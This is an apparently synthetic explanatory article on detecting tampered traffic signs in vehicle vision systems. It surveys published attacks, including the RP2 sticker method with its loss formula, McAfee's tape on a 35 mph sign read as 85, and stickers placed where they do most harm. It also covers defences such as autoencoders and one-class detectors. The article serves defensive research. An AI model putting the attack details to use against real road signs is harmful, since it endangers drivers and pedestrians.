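# Detecting and Cleaning Tampered Traffic Signs in Vision Systems

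## How vehicles read signs and how signs are altered

Traffic sign recognition is the automatic reading of road signs from a vehicle's camera. Ordinary cars show the result as a speed-limit symbol on the dashboard, and some automated vehicles act on it directly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence of a sign-reading camera for at least thirteen. Current systems almost exclusively use deep neural networks, programs that learn from labelled photographs how to label new images.

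Anyone can reach a road sign and alter it. A tampered sign is one whose surface somebody has deliberately altered after installation, whatever the motive. The alteration may be a football club's sticker, a spray-painted tag, or a pattern computed to make the network fail. People can usually still read such a sign, but a network may report a different sign or none. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that the task depends on camera images alone, so lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot correct an error.

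### From camera frame to vehicle

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures perhaps 25 frames a second, each showing a whole street scene. A neural network called a detector searches each frame for signs and draws a box around every one it finds. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this in a single fast pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then examine each one, which takes longer but tends to be more accurate.

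Software then cuts out the box and scales it to the fixed size the classifier accepts. One influential classifier took greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier scores every type of sign it knows, and the system reads the sign as the type with the highest score. Some systems combine detection and classification in one network.

A single frame may be blurred or badly lit, so a vehicle has reason to combine several. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, expected a car to classify about every tenth frame and take a majority vote. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a stop sign appeared on the display before the car reached it, but a new speed limit appeared only as the car passed the sign, where the limit begins to apply. Three of the four car models also kept a detected sign in memory until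 the car had passed its location, a design known as spatial memorisation.

A check for tampering can run at three points along this path. A check on the full frame can use the sign's surroundings and does not depend on the detector having found anything, but it must process a large image. A check on the crop examines far fewer pixels and can assume that they show a sign. A check beside the classifier can use the network's internal signals or compare its outputs when parts of the crop change.

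### Why a network misreads what a person reads easily

A person recognises a stop sign by its octagonal shape, red colour and four letters. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the right label scores highest on the training photographs, so the network can use any pixel pattern that helps, including patterns people ignore. An attacker with access to the network can compute, for every pixel, which small change raises the score of a wrong label. Changing one pixel this way has almost no effect, but changing thousands together can make the wrong label score higher than the right one. The altered image is then an adversarial example, which *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines as an altered input on which the classifier changes its answer but a human annotator does not.

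Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. An influential account from 2019 attributes it to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well on clean images but do not survive small changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute it to how networks store features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. If fifty features each overlap with a "speed limit" feature by 0.02, an attacker who raises all fifty by one unit also raises "speed limit" by one unit, although each contribution alone is negligible.

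In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability rose with the amount of overlap between features, and that training on attacked examples reduced both vulnerability and overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only whether such training reduces overlap, and their indirect measure suggested that it does. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) joins the two accounts by arguing that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

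Faint changes spread over a whole image are of little use on a street, because a camera may not pick them up and the attacker does not control the background. An adversarial patch avoids both problems. It is a printed pattern, confined to one region, designed by computation to make a network misread or miss an object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made one by pasting a trial pattern onto many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting it to raise the average probability the network gave to the label "toaster". Because the pattern was fitted to many scenes, it also worked in new ones. In one test, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a banana with 97% confidence, then reported a toaster with 99% confidence when the printed patch was placed on the table.

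Brown and colleagues explained the patch's effect by salience. A classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, so it learns to pick the most prominent, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) treats that explanation as refuted and contrasts it with LaVAN, a smaller patch with a similar effect, whose makers focused on weaknesses in the model. This matters for any detector that relies on a patch having unusual influence over the output.

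### The sticker experiments of 2017

The best-known attack on a road sign came a few months before the toaster. Eykholt and colleagues wanted stickers that would make a classifier read a real stop sign as Speed Limit 45 from many distances and angles. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, began with photographs of signs under varied conditions, to which they added artificial changes of brightness and position. They first let the computed pattern spread over the whole sign, under a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and noted where the changes gathered. Then they restricted the pattern to those weak areas with a mask, and computed it again by minimising

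λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*)

Here δ is the pattern and M is the mask. The first term keeps the visible change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term covers all the photographs x. In it, T moves and turns the pattern along with the sign, f is the classifier, and J measures how far the classifier's output is from the attacker's chosen label y*.

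Eykholt and colleagues shaped the mask to resemble graffiti because passers-by expect vandalism on signs and ignore it. They meant the stickers to "hide in the human psyche". One version spelled out words in a graffiti style, and another looked like abstract black and white art. For comparison, they also printed a full-size poster of a stop sign with a subtle pattern over its entire face.

They tested the altered signs on LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 types of American sign, from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The network classified the signs with the poster and the abstract stickers as "Speed Limit 45" every time. The graffiti lettering worked from 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures came at ten feet or less. The team then filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. The poster fooled the network in every sampled frame and the abstract stickers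 in 84.8%, while an unaltered stop sign was classified correctly throughout. A second network, trained mainly on German signs, classified a stop sign with abstract stickers as "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of the stationary positions and in 87.5% of the frames from the car.

These figures are for a classifier alone. The researchers knew the network's internals and cropped each sign by hand, so the attack did not have to work against a detector. When they cropped the images semi-randomly, the rate of the intended misreading fell to about 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on the German network. Counting any misreading, the rates were 90% and 100%. Lu and colleagues soon objected that the altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors. Song and colleagues, from the same group as Eykholt, then extended RP2 to detectors. Lu and colleagues also fooled a detector, although Pavlitska and colleagues note that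 this took large, visible changes to the sign.

### Kinds of attack and of attacker

A misclassification attack makes the vision system read one sign as another, as the 2017 stickers did. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong reading, and untargeted if any wrong reading will do. A hiding attack makes the detector miss the sign. An appearing attack makes it report a sign where no real one stands, for instance on a subtly altered advertisement. Checks that work on crops can't catch a hiding attack, because the detector draws no box around the sign and so there is no crop to check.

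Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its parameters, and can compute which changes will cause errors. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and may only be able to submit images and observe the outputs. Such an attacker can try a transfer attack, which is computed on a model the attacker has and then used on the target in the hope that both share a weakness. Transfer is the most realistic threat to commercial cars because their makers keep the systems closed.

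Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published hiding attacks, including RP2, and tested them on four recent car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, both against stop signs and both on the same car model. Attacks can therefore have a low average success rate across car models even when one model is highly vulnerable.

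### What a defence can aim at, and how to measure it

The simplest defences raise an alarm so that the vehicle does not rely on the reading. But an alarm leaves the vehicle without a reading, and it must still obey a stop sign. More ambitious defences try to recover the correct reading, for instance by covering or repainting the suspect region before classification. The strictest defences, such as *PatchCleanser* (2021), aim to prove that no patch up to a stated size could change the reading. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a system reads correctly and for which it can provide such a proof.

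Most detectors that raise alarms compute an anomaly score, which measures how far an image departs from what the detector treats as normal, and flag any image that scores above a threshold. Hypothetical counts for 1,000 signs show how researchers evaluate the results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered signs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Untampered signs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of tampered signs that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of untampered signs that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. A third of the 135 alarms are still false because untampered signs are much more common, and the imbalance is far greater on real roads.

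Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered sign scores higher than a randomly chosen untampered one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A detector with a high area can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates that a car needs.

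Average precision is the usual measure for systems that must also locate a sign or a patch. Precision is the share of reported detections that are real, and average precision averages that share as the system finds more of the objects present. The two detectors that Wang and colleagues used to compute their attacks scored 0.831 and 0.871 on unaltered images, averaged over object types.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong output. Eykholt and colleagues counted an image only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, so that ordinary errors did not inflate the rate. If the system has a tampering detector, an attack must fool the classifier without being flagged. If the classifier misreads six of the ten unflagged signs in the table as the attacker intended, the success rate is 6%. This rate applies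 only to the attacks tested, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may succeed much more often.

### The German benchmark and its limits

Much of the evidence on tampered signs comes from one collection, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes how they drew it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010. It holds 51,840 images in 43 classes, showing more than 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each taken as the car drove past. A committee of neural networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, against 98.84% for the average human participant. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the benchmark, lists a later network at 99.71%. The committee's few errors included signs partly obscured by reflections or graffiti, which people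 read easily.

The collection has drawbacks for research on tampering that are not apparent from its headline accuracy. The signs measure between 15 by 15 and 222 by 193 pixels, and on the smallest, a sticker covering a tenth of the sign occupies about twenty pixels. Each image is cropped with a narrow margin, so it cannot show whether an attack would survive a detector or whether a sign suits its street. The test images are also shuffled, so researchers cannot compare successive views of one sign. A companion set, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, provides full camera images, but only 900 of them.

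Images of tampered signs are scarce. GTSRB labels the type of sign but not tampering, although Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, found worn stickers common enough on the real signs they collected to add them to their artificial ones. Road maintenance datasets record damage but include few cases of vandalism. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) presents 970 pairs of photographs from the British highway authority, 20 of them labeled "vandalized". *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) uses 89 damaged signs that the researchers photographed, 317 from a public dataset and 300 made by digitally degrading images, with effects that included imitation graffiti and stickers. Examples of deliberate attacks are even scarcer, so researchers generally make their own, and the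 detection rates they report depend heavily on which alterations they chose.

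## Telling damage and graffiti from deliberate attack

A detection rate means little without a definition of what the detector should find. A sign's appearance can change for at least four reasons, and people call the sign "anomalous" in every case.

Wear is the gradual deterioration of a sign outdoors. Colours fade, dirt and rust build up, and the sheeting loses its retroreflectivity, the ability to send headlight beams back to the driver. Accidental damage comes from an unintended event, such as a lorry bending the plate. Vandalism is deliberate, but vandals don't have machines in mind when they paint tags on signs, cover them with stickers, or shoot at them with paintballs and bullets. An attack is an alteration meant to cause a misreading. Of these, only vandalism and attacks count as tampering.

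Only intention separates an attack from vandalism, and a camera cannot record intention. A strip of black tape in a given place produces the same pixels whether a vandal or an attacker put it there. Some researchers drop the distinction. *Detection of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which proposes a network that detects anomalies on signs, also counts naturally occurring changes as physical attacks.

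### Altered signs and misread signs

Two questions have factual answers regardless of motive: whether the sign's surface has changed since installation, and whether the network classifies it as a different sign from the one the road authority put up. All four combinations of yes and no occur, so a yes to one does not imply a yes to the other.

In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich trained 11 image classifiers on GTSRB. They tested the classifiers on five kinds of sign with the sort of stickers people already put on signs.

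| | Network reads the sign correctly | Network misreads the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Surface unaltered | A clean stop sign, in every video frame | A clean 30 km/h sign, in about 2% of frames |
| Surface altered | A stop sign with stickers in positions chosen to do harm | A 30 km/h sign with stickers in positions chosen to do harm |

Researchers first pasted stickers at random positions on benchmark images of traffic signs, matching each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the photograph. Up to five stickers, covering as much as a fifth of the sign, barely reduced accuracy. They then searched for harmful positions, still using stickers with ordinary printed designs. They tried every sticker in their pool at 100 random positions, kept the sticker and position that raised the network's error most, and repeated the search to add each further sticker.

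Finally, Bayzidi and colleagues put the chosen stickers on real signs and filmed them from a car approaching from 50 metres. Accuracy on the 30 km/h sign fell from 97.85% to 0.71%. It fell to 2.59% on the yield sign, 5.15% on no entry and 0.7% on children crossing, but stayed at 100% on the stop sign. They attribute the difference to where each sign carries its information. Only the digit 3 distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from a 20 or an 80, so one sticker can cover it. A stop sign has a four-letter word and an octagonal outline that no other class in the benchmark shares.

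Patterns computed to fool networks were less effective in the same field test. Accuracy on the 30 km/h sign was 29.22% with stickers made using RP2, the method from the 2017 stop sign experiments, and 100% with a "toaster" adversarial patch. Although these figures come from only two or three networks per sign, they suggest that a sticker's position can matter more than its printed pattern, which is a problem for any detector that looks for strange patterns.

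If the 3 on a 30 km/h sign is covered, a driver may be no more able to read the speed limit than the network is. The network's output is then wrong compared with the sign the authority installed, but the altered sign is not an adversarial example. People cannot read it either, so covering the digit is closer to destroying the sign than to deceiving the network.

It is easier to tell whether a sign's surface has changed than whether the recogniser has misread it. A detector can find surface changes by looking for edges, colours and shapes that do not belong on a sign. To catch a misreading, it needs information that the recogniser lacks or fails to use, because otherwise it would repeat the same mistake.

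### Hard cases

Graffiti that doesn't stop the network from classifying a sign correctly is one of the most awkward cases to handle. A maintenance crew wants to know that the surface has changed, but a vehicle gains nothing from an alarm.

Attack stickers can also imitate graffiti. The 2017 stickers relied on passers-by ignoring vandalism, and later work made the disguise simpler. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that one plain black or white sticker, digitally placed at the right point on Street View photographs of real signs, could make a small classifier of American signs choose a wrong label with up to 90% confidence. The researchers also found positions for one or two such stickers that worked on every sign they tested. These stickers differ from harmless ones only in their position and effect.

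The best-known case on a production car involved a strip of tape. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is the security company's own account of the work. Its researchers first tested their own classifier, connected to a webcam. It still read speed limit signs when they blocked part of the sign or placed stickers at random, but it failed when they put computed stickers in particular positions. When they then showed a 35 mph sign with such stickers to two 2016 Teslas, which used an older camera system from the supplier Mobileye, the cars displayed a speed limit of 85 mph.

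The researchers reduced the number of stickers to find when the trick would stop working. It still worked after they replaced the four stickers with one piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, the car set its speed to the false limit and accelerated. The driver braked well before it reached 85. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera did not make the mistake, though McAfee described that testing as very limited.

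The tape on the 35 sign was meant as an attack but looked like trivial vandalism. It is disputed whether it was an adversarial example. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's reply that such a change can also fool human drivers. McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. That does not answer Mobileye, because somebody who took the sign for a genuine 85 would not have noticed an alteration either. A count of how many people read 35 and how many read 85 would be more useful, but McAfee's account does not give one.

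A snow-covered sign is neither damaged nor tampered with, because the snow melts and leaves the sign unchanged. The network may still misread or miss it. A detector for unusual signs should flag it, but a detector for tampering should not. The approaching vehicle should distrust the reading whatever the cause, but whoever responds needs to know the cause to decide whether to send a repair crew, call the police or wait for the snow to melt.

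An attacker can also replace the whole face of a sign. Pavlitska and colleagues note that somebody could easily print an altered sign and put it up in place of the real one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used this method, starting from 25 high-resolution printing templates of speed limit signs. The researchers chose speed limits because most commercial systems at the time recognised nothing else. *DARTS* (2018) also made adversarial images from company logos and blank circular signs. Putting up one of those where no sign stood before is an appearing attack, since no installed sign is tampered with.

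A replaced sign face has no sticker edge and no original surface left around the alteration. In the extreme case, the attacker mounts a genuine 80 sign over a 30. The network then classifies the visible sign correctly but gets the road's speed limit wrong. Nothing in that single image is abnormal, so the swap can be detected only by checking a record of which sign belongs at that location.

### How road maintenance research finds damage

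Road authorities have wanted automatic inspection for years because sending people to look at every sign is slow and expensive. Their research is limited to detecting whether a sign's surface has changed, and it has run into a problem that security researchers also face.

In *MFL-YOLO*, Chen and Ren (2023) started with 503 damaged signs of 35 types, photographed on Chinese city streets. The signs were bent, cracked, worn or tilted. They first trained a detector on these signs alone, and it also flagged intact signs. Because every training example was a damaged sign, the detector could succeed in training by finding signs, without learning to recognise damage. When Chen and Ren added intact signs as a second class, the network had to learn to tell the two apart, and false detections fell sharply.

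The same thing can happen to an attack detector. If its training data contain clean signs and signs with attack stickers, but no signs with harmless stickers, it can succeed by learning to find stickers.

Damage often sits at the edge of a sign, while the standard YOLOv5s detector concentrated on the centre. That detector analyses an image at three levels, from fine texture at the low level to overall meaning at the high level. Chen and Ren found that all three attended to much the same area, so they added a penalty to the training objective:

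L = 4·Sim(low, high) − 0.5·Sim(low, middle) − 0.5·Sim(middle, high)

Sim measures how similar two levels' internal maps are, from 0 to 1. Training reduces L, which makes the low and high levels' maps less similar so that the two levels pick up different details. The middle level stays similar to both and passes information between them. Another added term trains each level to distinguish damaged signs from intact ones.

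The result is usually given as an F1 score, which combines precision P with the true positive rate R as 2PR/(P + R), so a detector scores well only if both are high. With the changes, F1 rose from 85.7 to 90.0 out of 100, and mean average precision from 88.2% to 93.3%. However, Chen and Ren expanded the 503 damaged signs to 2,165 images by cropping, flipping and relighting them, and took an equal number of intact signs from other collections, so some of the network's success may come from differences between cameras and locations, which would not help it on a new road.

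Unbalanced data can make a result look better than it is. In *Automated Road Safety*, Merolla, Latorre and colleagues (2024) reported 81% accuracy for a network that sorted signs into damaged and undamaged for a town in Molise, Italy. Their data had 203 damaged signs and 46 undamaged ones, so labelling every sign "damaged" would have scored 82%. The follow-up, *Improving Road Safety with AI* (2025), used 6,025 damaged and 34,315 undamaged signs and reached about 90%, while labelling every sign "undamaged" would have scored 85%. Both versions put graffiti, stickers, rust and bending into a single "damaged" class, so neither could distinguish a tampered sign from a rusty one, even if it made no errors.

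*A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, from the University of Missouri, scores a sign's condition rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. The researchers trained three vision-language models, networks that describe images in words, to give five words each on a sign's legibility, colour, surface and surroundings. Software turned the words into scores, mostly according to how positive they were. For night-time visibility, the researchers used lidar to measure how strongly the sign reflected laser light back.

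On 412 test images, descriptions from the two better models scored 0.67 to 0.76 for similarity to human annotators' descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score compares wording and does not measure the share of damaged signs the system would find. In a separate trial on 462 signs, the system marked 68 for immediate replacement, all because of poor retroreflectivity. It flagged no signs for stickers or graffiti, so the trial did not show that it can find either on the road. The lidar calibration was also unreliable. The formula for converting laser brightness ρ into retroreflectivity was −285.9 + 392.3ρ, which gives a physically impossible value of about −158 for a stop sign with ρ = 0.326. The researchers themselves called such estimates meaningless.

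### Comparing a sign with its own earlier photograph

Road authorities often hold old photographs of the signs they inspect. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification*, a University of Cambridge study, used 970 image pairs from National Highways to test whether such photographs help identify defects. Each pair shows a sign undamaged and again at a later inspection. The nine labels cover a tilted, deformed or rotten post, a detached, deformed, aged, vandalised or dirty face, and no defect. A sign can have several defects at once.

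The researchers trained several models on very few examples, with a minimum of between one and eight per label, and averaged the results over five divisions of the data. The best was a vision-language model that received both photographs and an instruction to use the older one as a guide. With eight examples per label, it was much better at detecting whether a sign had any defect (F1 of 0.940) than at identifying which defects it had (0.601). The best of the other models scored 0.479 on the type of defect. A security system needs to identify the type, because a sticker over a digit and a layer of dirt call for different responses.

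The older photograph helped only slightly. It raised the best model's score for identifying the type of defect by 0.008 to 0.038, and the gain was statistically significant with one or eight training examples per label but not with two or four. The simpler models showed no consistent benefit. Before any training, the best model labelled almost every sign defective when it was also given the older photograph. One likely reason is that photographs taken at different times differ in light, angle and background even when the sign has not changed, and a model has to learn which differences to ignore.

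A reference photograph could help security more than that small gain suggests. Rust and bent plates are visible without an older photograph, so comparing against one adds little. But if someone has replaced the sign's face, the comparison may be the only evidence. The Cambridge researchers did not test that case, and their data contain no attacks.

### What inspection research offers security, and what it lacks

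The reference photograph is the more promising contribution. A detector that checks whether a sign has changed does not need examples of every possible attack, and disguising a sticker as graffiti does not help an attacker because the comparison reveals both. However, harmless graffiti also triggers an alarm. A vehicle would need an accurate position, a stored image of each sign and prompt updates whenever the authority legitimately changed a sign. If someone tampered with a sign before the reference photograph was taken, the comparison would treat the altered version as normal.

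Inspection research also provides pictures of real damage, which can be used to train a security detector not to flag such damage as an attack. *CueCAn* (2023) presents video of 10,000 signs on Asian roads with labels for damage, tilt and obstruction. Artificial wear can add variety. Sielemann and colleagues trained a network on just over 200 worn German signs to turn clean drawings into weathered ones. The network can weather any number of signs, but it learned what wear looks like only from that small set.

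This research does not consider attackers, who, unlike rust, can seek out the kind of damage that an inspection network overlooks. Suppose a system misses one altered sign in ten. That is a good result for a road authority, since it finds the other nine and can catch the last one next year. But an attacker who discovers which alteration the system misses can use it every time.

Maintenance priorities can also put a sign that a machine reads correctly ahead of one that it misreads. Some earlier inspection systems that the Cambridge study reviews graded damage by how much of the sign was covered. A standard American speed limit sign measures 24 by 30 inches, so McAfee's tape covered well under 1% of it and would have ranked near the bottom on that scale. The stop sign that Bayzidi and colleagues covered with stickers would have ranked far higher, although their networks read it correctly in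 every frame.

### Why scarce vandalism data weakens claims about false alarms

Only 20 signs in the National Highways collection have vandalised faces. At least eight of them were used for training, which leaves at most 12 for testing, so a single error changes the detection rate for vandalism by at least eight percentage points. The study reports an average over all defect types but no separate score for vandalism.

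Twenty signs are also too few to support a claim that a detector ignores harmless graffiti. If an attack detector raised no alarm on any of the 20, its true rate of unnecessary alarms on such signs could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 harmlessly vandalised signs and no alarms. The signs would have to be varied as well. National Highways manages motorways and major roads in England, so its vandalised signs may look little like those in a city centre.

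Testing a detector only on clean signs hides the false alarms it raises on signs with harmless damage or graffiti. For example, if 500 of 10,000 signs carry harmless stickers, a detector that flags 1% of clean signs and 40% of stickered ones would raise 95 false alarms on the clean signs and 200 on the stickered ones, an overall rate of nearly 3%. A test on clean signs alone would give a rate of 1% and leave out the stickered signs, which cause two thirds of the false alarms.

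Tests with artificial graffiti only partly show how a detector handles real graffiti, because it may respond to the way software blends paint into a photograph. The false positive rate also excludes alarms on signs with harmless tags, because those signs have been tampered with. Such an alarm is still unnecessary if the vehicle's network reads the sign correctly. A low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will behave on a street full of stickers, unless the researchers report harmlessly altered signs separately.

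## Measuring distance from clean signs

Because pictures of tampered signs are scarce, many detectors are trained only on clean signs and flag any image that differs too much from them. This means they can in principle catch new kinds of attack. The most common way to measure the difference is to have a network reconstruct the image, then compare the reconstruction with the original.

### Copying a sign and measuring the error

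An autoencoder is a network that does this. Its first half, the encoder f, compresses the image x into a short list of numbers. Its second half, the decoder g, expands the list into a new image, x′ = g(f(x)). Training adjusts both halves to make x′ as close as possible to x when x is a clean sign. Because the list is much shorter than the image, the network has to rely on what clean signs have in common, such as a red ring around a white disc.

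To check a new sign, the software subtracts the copy from the original and averages the squared differences over all n pixel values:

E(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This reconstruction error is the anomaly score, and the detector flags the sign if E(x) exceeds a threshold T. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, give two usual choices for T: the largest error on any training image, or a high percentile of those errors, such as the 90th, which a few odd images can't distort. But the 90th percentile flags a tenth of the training images by construction, which is far too high a rate for use in a car.

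In this invented example, pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the copy of an ordinary clean sign is off by 0.05 at every pixel. The mean squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. If a sticker covers 4% of the sign, the copy shows a clean surface there and is off by 0.6, so the error rises to 0.96 × 0.0025 + 0.04 × 0.36 = 0.0168. A sticker half that size gives about 0.0097. A clean sign in the glare of a low sun, with a copy that is off by 0.12 everywhere, has an error of 0.0144. Any threshold low enough to catch the smaller sticker therefore also flags the clean sign in glare.

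Over many signs, moving the threshold might give these results, which are also invented:

| Threshold | Tampered signs missed, of 100 | Clean signs flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 5 | 120 |
| 0.012 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.016 | 45 | 8 |

Some types of sign are also harder to copy than others. A single threshold for all types would raise too many false alarms on detailed signs and miss too much tampering on simple ones, so designers can set a separate threshold for each type.

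### Two detectors built for signs

In the Tallinn master's thesis *Automatic Visual Traffic Sign Damage Detection Using Deep Learning Algorithms*, Ersü (2023) trained autoencoders on tightly cropped GTSRB signs scaled to 48 by 48 pixels. The two main scores are RMSE, the square root of the error above, and SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. SSIM normally equals 1 for identical images, but Ersü used it as a distance, so 0 means a perfect copy and higher scores mean a worse one.

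For each type of sign, Ersü computed the mean score of the clean test images and proposed possible thresholds up to two standard deviations above it. Photographs of damaged signs were hard to find, so Ersü printed random characters on clean ones. These are the SSIM distances for four of the six types reported:

| Sign | Clean, mean | Mean + 2 standard deviations | One character, mean | Two characters, mean | Three characters, mean |
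|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 0.119 | 0.245 | 0.237 | 0.343 | 0.423 |
| Stop | 0.183 | 0.372 | 0.287 | 0.365 | 0.433 |
| No entry | 0.176 | 0.323 | 0.310 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Road construction | 0.226 | 0.417 | 0.309 | 0.382 | 0.454 |

The score rises with the amount of damage for all six types of sign. However, with the threshold at two standard deviations, the average sign with one painted character passes as clean in every type, and the average stop or road construction sign still passes with two. The thesis gives no detection rate. Its conclusion uses 0.6 as an example threshold, at which the average sign with five characters would pass in five of the six types.

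Ersü also scored a few photographs of signs with real damage. A 30 sign with a red sticker and white paint scored 0.312, while a rusty one scored 0.64. That order may suit a maintenance crew, but a security check needs the stickered sign to score higher than the rusty one.

At first Ersü trained a separate network for each type of sign. The software had to load a new 135-megabyte file whenever the type changed, and it processed only 2.6 frames per second. A single network for all types processed 26.4 frames per second, but it sometimes rebuilt a badly damaged sign as a different sign. Separate networks might also help detect misread signs, though the thesis does not pursue this. A no entry sign with a defect scored 0.176 with its own network, no worse than the average clean sign, but it scored between 0.81 and 0.85 with the networks for four other types. If an attack made the classifier misread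 a sign, the software would pick the wrong network and the score might rise sharply. This is less likely to work for a 30 misread as an 80, because the two signs differ only in one digit.

*Detection of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* uses an autoencoder to detect abnormal signs and a second network to generate clean versions of them. The autoencoder had an average accuracy of 0.84 and an average F1 score of 0.82 over several kinds of attack that the researchers designed. The false positive rate cannot be determined from these two figures alone, because it also depends on the share of abnormal signs in the test. If the figures came from a single test in which half the signs were abnormal, the detector would have caught about 73% of those and flagged about 5% of the normal ones. If 40% were abnormal, it would have caught about 91% and flagged about 21%.

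### Drawing a boundary around clean signs

One-class methods work without a copy. They turn each image into a point in a feature space and draw a boundary around most of the clean points. An image that falls outside the boundary is anomalous. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to pack the clean points into a small sphere and uses each image's distance from the centre as its anomaly score.

Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2019), in *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*, proposed a variant called OC-NN. It takes the encoder from a trained autoencoder and adds a small network that reduces the features x to one number, ŷ = w·h(Vx), where V and w are weights and h is a simple function. An image is anomalous if ŷ falls below a cut-off r. Training minimises

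½‖w‖² + ½‖V‖² + (1/ν) · average of max(0, r − ŷ) − r

The first two terms keep the weights small. The third penalises training images that score below r, and the last pushes r upwards, which tightens the boundary. The designer chooses ν, the share of training images to leave outside the boundary. Chalapathy and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the best r is the score with a share ν of the training images below it. For example, if nine images have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and ν is 0.33, the best r is 3.

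One test of OC-NN used 1,050 GTSRB stop signs and 100 images altered with Boundary Attack. This black-box method starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the clean photograph while keeping the wrong label. The area under the ROC curve was 0.635 for OC-NN, about 0.67 for Deep SVDD, 0.791 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.874 for a "robust" autoencoder, which sets aside whatever is hard to copy. On these signs, copying the image worked better than drawing a boundary around clean examples.

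Even those scores may overstate how well the methods work. Chalapathy and colleagues included the attacked images in the training set and set ν to the actual share of anomalies, which a carmaker would not know. They also report that the outliers were stop signs that were badly cropped or seen from odd angles.

In *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection*, Park, Jung and Teoh (2020) trained an autoencoder, DCAE, on 780 clean stop signs and no attacked images. They trained it so that every list of numbers within a fixed range decodes to something like a normal sign. Unfamiliar images tend to be encoded in the same range, so their copies also look like normal signs and match the originals poorly. DCAE compares each original with its copy using the internal features of another network trained to tell real images from generated ones.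 On 270 clean test signs and 20 attacked with Boundary Attack, the area under the curve was 0.929.

There are only 20 attacked images, so each one accounts for up to 0.05 of that area. A second way of scoring the same network gave 0.877, and a single image could explain almost all of the difference. The 270 clean images are also less varied than their number suggests, because with 30 pictures of each physical sign, they show about nine stop signs.

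The kind of attack matters more, because a high score against Boundary Attack is weak evidence that the method would detect stickers. Boundary Attack makes faint changes all over a digital image, and nobody printed or photographed the results. An autoencoder tends to smooth such noise away, which raises the reconstruction error wherever the noise lies. Park and colleagues saw this happen in their reconstructions. A white sticker has flat colour and little noise, and it changes only a few pixels, but by a lot.

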